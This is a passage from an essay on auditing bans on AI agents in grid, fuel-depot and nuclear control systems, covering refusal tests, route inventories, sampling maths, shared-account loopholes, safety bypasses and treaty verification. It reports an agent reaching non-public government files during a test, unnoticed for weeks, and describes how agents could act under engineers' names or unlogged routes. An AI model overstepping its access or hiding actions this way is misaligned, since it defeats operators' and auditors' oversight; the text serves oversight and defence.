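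Cryptography raises a similar problem. An algorithm that looks secure today may turn out to have a mathematical weakness, and a large enough quantum computer could break some of the algorithms now in use. Newer "post-quantum" algorithms are meant to withstand such computers.

The depot's enforcement point uses cryptography to identify the agent and to bind the operator's approval to one command. If an intruder could forge signatures, a false approval would pass the enforcement point's check and be indistinguishable from a real one in the log. The limits would still hold, because checking that 95 is more than 80 needs no cryptography, so the intruder could move the set point only between 60% and 80%.

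Long-lived equipment is the most exposed to quantum attacks on signatures. A controller that checks its maker's signature on new firmware may stay in service for 20 years, and the owner may have to replace it if it can't switch to another algorithm. The NCSC advises plants to choose protocols that can change algorithms. CISA often prefers signatures to encryption in OT, partly because an expired certificate then needn't halt the process, so weak signatures would be a particular problem there. Owners can prepare by listing where they use signatures and planning a move to post-quantum algorithms.

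Every action in an exclusion zone should have at least one barrier that doesn't depend on software. For the trip level at the depot, a key switch that physically breaks the circuit would be enough and would cost very little. Transmission relays could have the same kind of switch, and an engineer would visit whenever the settings need to change.

A settlement system is harder to protect this way. It has to accept messages from banks all day, so nobody can cut the connection or make it one-way, and the actuator is itself a program. The central bank can require staff to be physically present to change that program, but it has to rely on digital signatures for the payments themselves, so replacing any weak ones is urgent. If the bank doubts the signatures before it has replaced them, it could at least close the system for a few hours.

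## How can an auditor tell whether a ban is being kept?

Owners don't always keep technical barriers in place. Someone leaves a key switch at Program, or a supplier adds a link that goes around a gate. Somebody therefore has to check, and the obvious thing to ask for is the log. Suppose a substation's log for the past year contains no command from an AI agent to any protected device. There are at least five possible explanations:

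- No agent could send such a command.
- An agent could have sent one but never tried.
- An agent sent one under an engineer's name.
- An agent sent one by a route that nobody logs.
- The logging had stopped, or somebody had edited the log.

A log that shows no use of a forbidden route may mean that no such route exists, or that one exists but nobody has used it. The owner has kept the ban only if no route exists, because under the model clause a forbidden route is a breach even if it is never used.

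Some invented figures show how little a clean log adds. Suppose 1 substation in 10 has a forbidden route, and such a route leaves a trace in the log 30% of the time. After a clean log, the chance that this substation has one is

(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.07

so it has fallen only from 10% to 7%. A clean result from a test that finds 90% of forbidden routes would reduce it to about 1%.

### Better evidence than an empty log

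| Evidence | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI components | Compares the owner's list with installed software, purchases and suppliers' statements | A feature that a supplier switches on later |
| Map of routes | Follows every path to a protected device, and checks the drawing against cables and accounts | A link that is on neither the drawing nor the auditor's own survey |
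| Refusal test | Sends forbidden commands on a safe copy of the system | Any difference between the copy and the site |
| Physical inspection | Looks at key switches, one-way gateways and cables | Whatever changes after the visit |

The refusal test is the most direct. The substation has 12 breakers and 40 relays on its list, and the model clause forbids six acts on each, so there are at most 312 forbidden commands. A script can send them all in a few minutes from each account and computer that an agent can use, and the enforcement point has to refuse and record every one. The auditor should also try an expired approval and an approval meant for a different relay. The test should include a few permitted commands as well, because a copy that somebody has switched off would refuse everything.

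The copy has to run the same software and rules as the real site, which the auditor can check by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. But the copy can't reveal a forgotten radio link at the real substation, so the auditor still needs the map and a visit. A photograph of the key switch shows only where the key was at the time, so the auditor should turn the key to Run and confirm that a change to a spare controller fails.

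### When random checks are enough

A large grid company might have tens of thousands of access routes, meaning combinations of an account, a computer and a device it can reach. If 1% of them break the rule, the chance that a random check finds nothing wrong is 0.99. The chance that n checks all find nothing is 0.99ⁿ, and the auditor wants that to be no more than 5%:

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

If 1% of routes are bad, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The rule of three gives about the same number, 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300. This assumes that the auditor recognises every bad route they check. An auditor who recognises only 80% of them needs 373 checks.

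Checking a random sample of 299 routes is a good way to find out whether a company is generally careless, but it will probably miss a single hidden route. If one route in 10,000 is bad, the sample has a 3% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take 9,500 checks. Even if all 299 routes are clean, about 100 of the 10,000 could still be bad.

An auditor draws a sample from a list, so a route that isn't on the list can't be selected. Sampling therefore suits records that exist in large numbers, such as approvals and training certificates. The auditor needs a full inventory where a single route could cause a disaster, as a route to a shutdown's trip level could.

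Nobody can be sure that an inventory is full, but two separate ones allow an estimate. Suppose the owner's drawing shows 90 routes, the auditor's own survey finds 80, and 72 are on both. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to count fish:

90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

The two lists together contain 98 different routes, so about two are probably missing from both. That estimate assumes the lists miss routes independently, but a link everyone has forgotten is likely to be on neither, so the real number is probably higher. Records of network traffic would make a useful third list, though a link that carries no traffic won't appear in them. In August, the US energy regulator approved a standard on monitoring traffic inside grid networks, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*.

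### What the December 2025 guidance adds

CISA and its partners recommend much of the record-keeping that an auditor would want. Operators should inventory every AI component in their operational technology and anything that relies on one. They should log each component's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and identify the AI in the log separately from any person or ordinary machine.

The guidance also covers AI built into other products. Operators should contractually require vendors to give explicit details of AI features, and ask for a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. Vendors should explain where the models run and tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A small utility may lack the bargaining power to get all this from a large supplier. A regulator could solve that by making disclosure a condition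 for getting software on the approved list.

CISA warns that AI decisions are hard to trace or explain, which can complicate a regulator's audit. This is an underrated argument for a flat ban. To check a ban, an auditor has to know which program could send a command. Under graded autonomy, the auditor may also have to work out whether the command was justified.

In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered 12 utilities to report every use of AI in their operations by 16 November, including its purpose and the level of human oversight, according to *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on security rules. The regulators cited the risk in a "growing dependency" on AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). An official who presented the order called it "step zero", which seems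 right, because a list of uses shows an auditor where to start looking for routes into control loops but doesn't show the routes themselves.

### How a shared password defeats an audit

Suppose four engineers and a maintenance agent all use an account called "maint1" at a petrol depot, and the log shows that at 02:14 maint1 changed the trip level from 90% to 110%. The change was a dangerous mistake whoever made it, and it was also a breach of the ban if the agent did. The auditor can't tell who made it, and the owner can truthfully report that no entry in the log names an agent.

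Giving the agent its own account and key fixes this case if nobody else can use them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, protect badly or share among several agents. Whoever holds the key can act as the trusted agent. The agencies recommend regularly comparing the register of trusted agents with the agents actually running. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs.

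A separate account doesn't help if the agent works inside an engineer's open session, because the log will correctly record the engineer's account. The auditor then has to check records outside the log, such as door records and shift rosters, which might show that no engineer was in the building when a change was made at 02:14. The auditor can also compare the relays' present settings with the signed approvals. If a relay's settings have changed 41 times and there are 40 approvals, the owner needs to explain the extra change, whatever name is on it.

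Somebody also has to check what the agent is doing often enough to catch violations. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government health statistics site during an internal test. Ampyx Cyber notes that OpenAI ran both the models and the test environment, yet did not learn of this until 11 August, about eight weeks later. A utility that rents an agent will usually see less of the agent's activity than the developer can.

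### Bypasses that nobody recorded

Safety engineers have long had to track protections that people switch off for good reasons. A bypass stops a safety device from acting so that staff can start, test or repair the equipment. The danger is that the bypass stays on afterwards.

The US offshore regulator, BSEE, inspected five oil and gas platforms in the Gulf, each with a different operator. BSEE (2025) found that operators had policies for tagging and tracking bypasses, but staff were not adequately recording them. On several platforms, the data historian, the software that stores past alarms and control actions, wasn't working. Some operators' procedures called for audits of the bypasses, but BSEE received none for these platforms.

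One platform was producing with its entire safety system bypassed. A project team had changed the control program to bypass groups of devices during construction work, while the platform was shut down. Nobody changed it back before production restarted, and nobody knew the safety system was still bypassed. If an auditor had asked for a list of active bypasses, staff might have left these out without meaning to mislead.

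Five platforms chosen for their risk can't show how common this is, and there seems to be no published figure for the share of safety functions that are in bypass or overdue for a test. The nearest figure covers every kind of failing. *Revealing weak signals from offshore inspection* (2023), from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), reports that 1 in 4 offshore inspections found something significantly below the legal standard. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) names failures to isolate equipment safely as one of the main causes of oil and gas leaks on British installations. An HSE inspector, quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *HSE highlights ‘inadequate’ offshore isolation practices*, blamed people for not following the procedures, which were fine as written.

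Even short bypasses can make a shutdown system much less reliable. A system that fails on 0.5% of demands meets SIL 2. If it is also bypassed for 1% of the year, which is less than four days, its probability of failure on demand rises to about 1.5%, and it drops to SIL 1.

BSEE recommends that each log entry identify the device, give the reason for the bypass, and record when staff applied and removed it. For an exclusion zone, the entry should also name the person outside the site who approved the bypass and state when it expires. At that time, the enforcement point should start refusing commands again without anyone having to remove the bypass. Bypasses should also be as narrow as possible. BSEE found operators using a "maintenance bypass" that disabled both the high-pressure and low-pressure trips, although startup sometimes required disabling only the low-pressure one. Similarly, an engineer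 who has to change one relay shouldn't use a bypass that covers all 40.

### Who checks, and when to check again

The process-plant standard IEC 61511 requires a functional safety assessment, in which a team judges whether the safety system does what the hazard analysis calls for. At least one senior assessor must come from outside the project team. The assessment takes place at several stages, including before the hazard is first present, after a period of operation and after a modification. An audit of a ban could follow the same timetable. The regulator could choose the assessor, since one hired by the plant manager has a reason to soften criticism.

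The rule about modifications is harder to apply to AI because changes can happen without anyone at the plant requesting them. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* gives the examples of a vendor turning on a feature in a product the utility approved two years ago, and an employee connecting an approved tool to new data. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* lists changes that should reopen an approval. Most of them are in the left column below, and the right column suggests what to repeat under a ban.

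| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New account or key for an agent | Comparison with the register; refusal test from that account |
| Wider permissions | Refusal test |
| New connection to a system or data source | Map of routes |
| New version of the agent's model | Planted requests to the human approvers |
| Changed approval step | Map of routes and planted requests |
| New feature from the supplier | Inventory, then whichever of the others it affects |

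As with the Simplex guard, the refusal test needn't be repeated just because the model is new. But the approvers do need retesting, because they may have learned to spot the old model's mistakes, and the new model's may look more convincing.

### How grid audits work

North America already has an inspection system that could check compliance with a ban on agents in the grid. NERC writes the security standards and delegates most of the monitoring and enforcement to six regional bodies. The federal regulator, FERC, also leads some audits. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes the procedure. Auditors first request data and discuss the answers by phone and video. They then visit the site, where they interview managers and the staff who do the work, watch demonstrations and inspect equipment in the field. For some requirements, they check a sample.

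In its 2025 audits, FERC found that most of what utilities did met the mandatory requirements, but some companies had left small generators out of their capacity totals. Those totals matter because a control centre that runs 1,500 MW or more of generation in one grid has to meet stricter rules. FERC's auditors have found companies running more than 500 such generators with a combined capacity of over 1,700 MVA (roughly 1,700 MW). Auditors checking a cap on the power an agent can switch would likewise need to add up the total themselves.

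The 2026 audits found AI tools increasingly embedded in the networks that the security standards cover. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that utilities generally controlled the tools' access, but in different ways. FERC's examples were general assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. There is no ban on agents, so the auditors couldn't report a breach of one.

According to Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits*, penalties vary with the severity of the risk. Federal law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day, but they are usually far lower, and regulators close many minor cases without a fine once the utility has fixed the problem. In 2019 one company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations, a record at the time.

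The penalty needed to deter a breach depends on the chance of getting caught. If breaking a ban saves a utility $2 million a year and auditors have a 1 in 5 chance of finding the breach in any year, the penalty has to exceed $10 million a year to make the breach unprofitable. Raising the chance of detection to 4 in 5 lowers that figure to $2.5 million. Utilities that report their own breaches should pay much less, because otherwise an engineer who finds a forgotten link has a reason to remove it without reporting it.

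### Can states check each other's nuclear command software?

All of these methods require the owner to let the auditor in. No treaty has given one country the right to inspect another's nuclear command software. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed inspectors to count the warheads on a missile but not to see how a launch order would reach it. Those inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

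A promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch missiles would be as hard to check as a 1994 promise about missile targets, and nearly as easy to reverse. That year presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their countries would stop aiming missiles at each other. The targets were computer settings, so neither side could check that the other had changed them, and a crew could restore them within minutes.

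Suppose a government let inspectors into a launch centre. They could see the two key switches and confirm that a person has to turn each one. If they could also open the cabinets, they could trace the wires and look for a way to bypass the keys. With access to the source code, they could compile it and compare the result with the installed program. These checks would provide fairly good evidence, but only about that launch centre on that day.

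An inspection would reveal much less about the system as a whole. The host decides which sites to declare, and one undeclared route would be enough to evade the ban. The host could also install different software after the inspectors left. Inspectors at a launch centre could not tell whether an AI model had assessed the warning, or whether officers further up simply approve what a model recommends.

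Governments also have reasons for secrecy besides hiding a breach. Inspecting the software and wiring could reveal security flaws, how long an order takes to arrive, and which links an enemy would have to cut. A country that learned how to block its rival's launch orders might be more tempted to strike first, so a thorough inspection could make war more likely. Inspectors might also plant malicious code or devices in the equipment.

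Researchers have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads, whose designs are also secret. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it is built. The host secretly loads a set of detectors with the negative of the pattern that a real warhead would produce. If the inspected warhead matches, the two patterns add up to a uniform result that reveals nothing about the design.

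Cryptographers could in principle do something comparable for software. A government would hand over a digital fingerprint of its launch program, then prove mathematically, without revealing the code, that this program never sends an order without two separate inputs. The proof would not show that the computers in the launch centres run that program, or that a person supplied the inputs. Other proposals would verify limits on AI by monitoring the chips in large data centres, as Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 for the training of large models. These are poorly suited to nuclear command, because a model that assesses radar tracks might run on a single computer in a bunker.

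Some proposals require less access. In 2021 Congress ordered an independent review of America's safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington think tank, has urged other nuclear powers to do the same. A government could include AI in such a review and publish a summary. Rivals would have to take the summary on trust, but the reviewers might find a route that the government didn't know about.

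Countries could also share warnings instead of software. In December 1999, Russian and American officers watched for missile launches together at an air base in Colorado, in case the date change to 2000 caused false alarms. The two governments agreed the following year to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Such a centre would give a president who receives an alarm, perhaps from a faulty model, someone on the other side to ask, though it wouldn't detect a breach of any ban.
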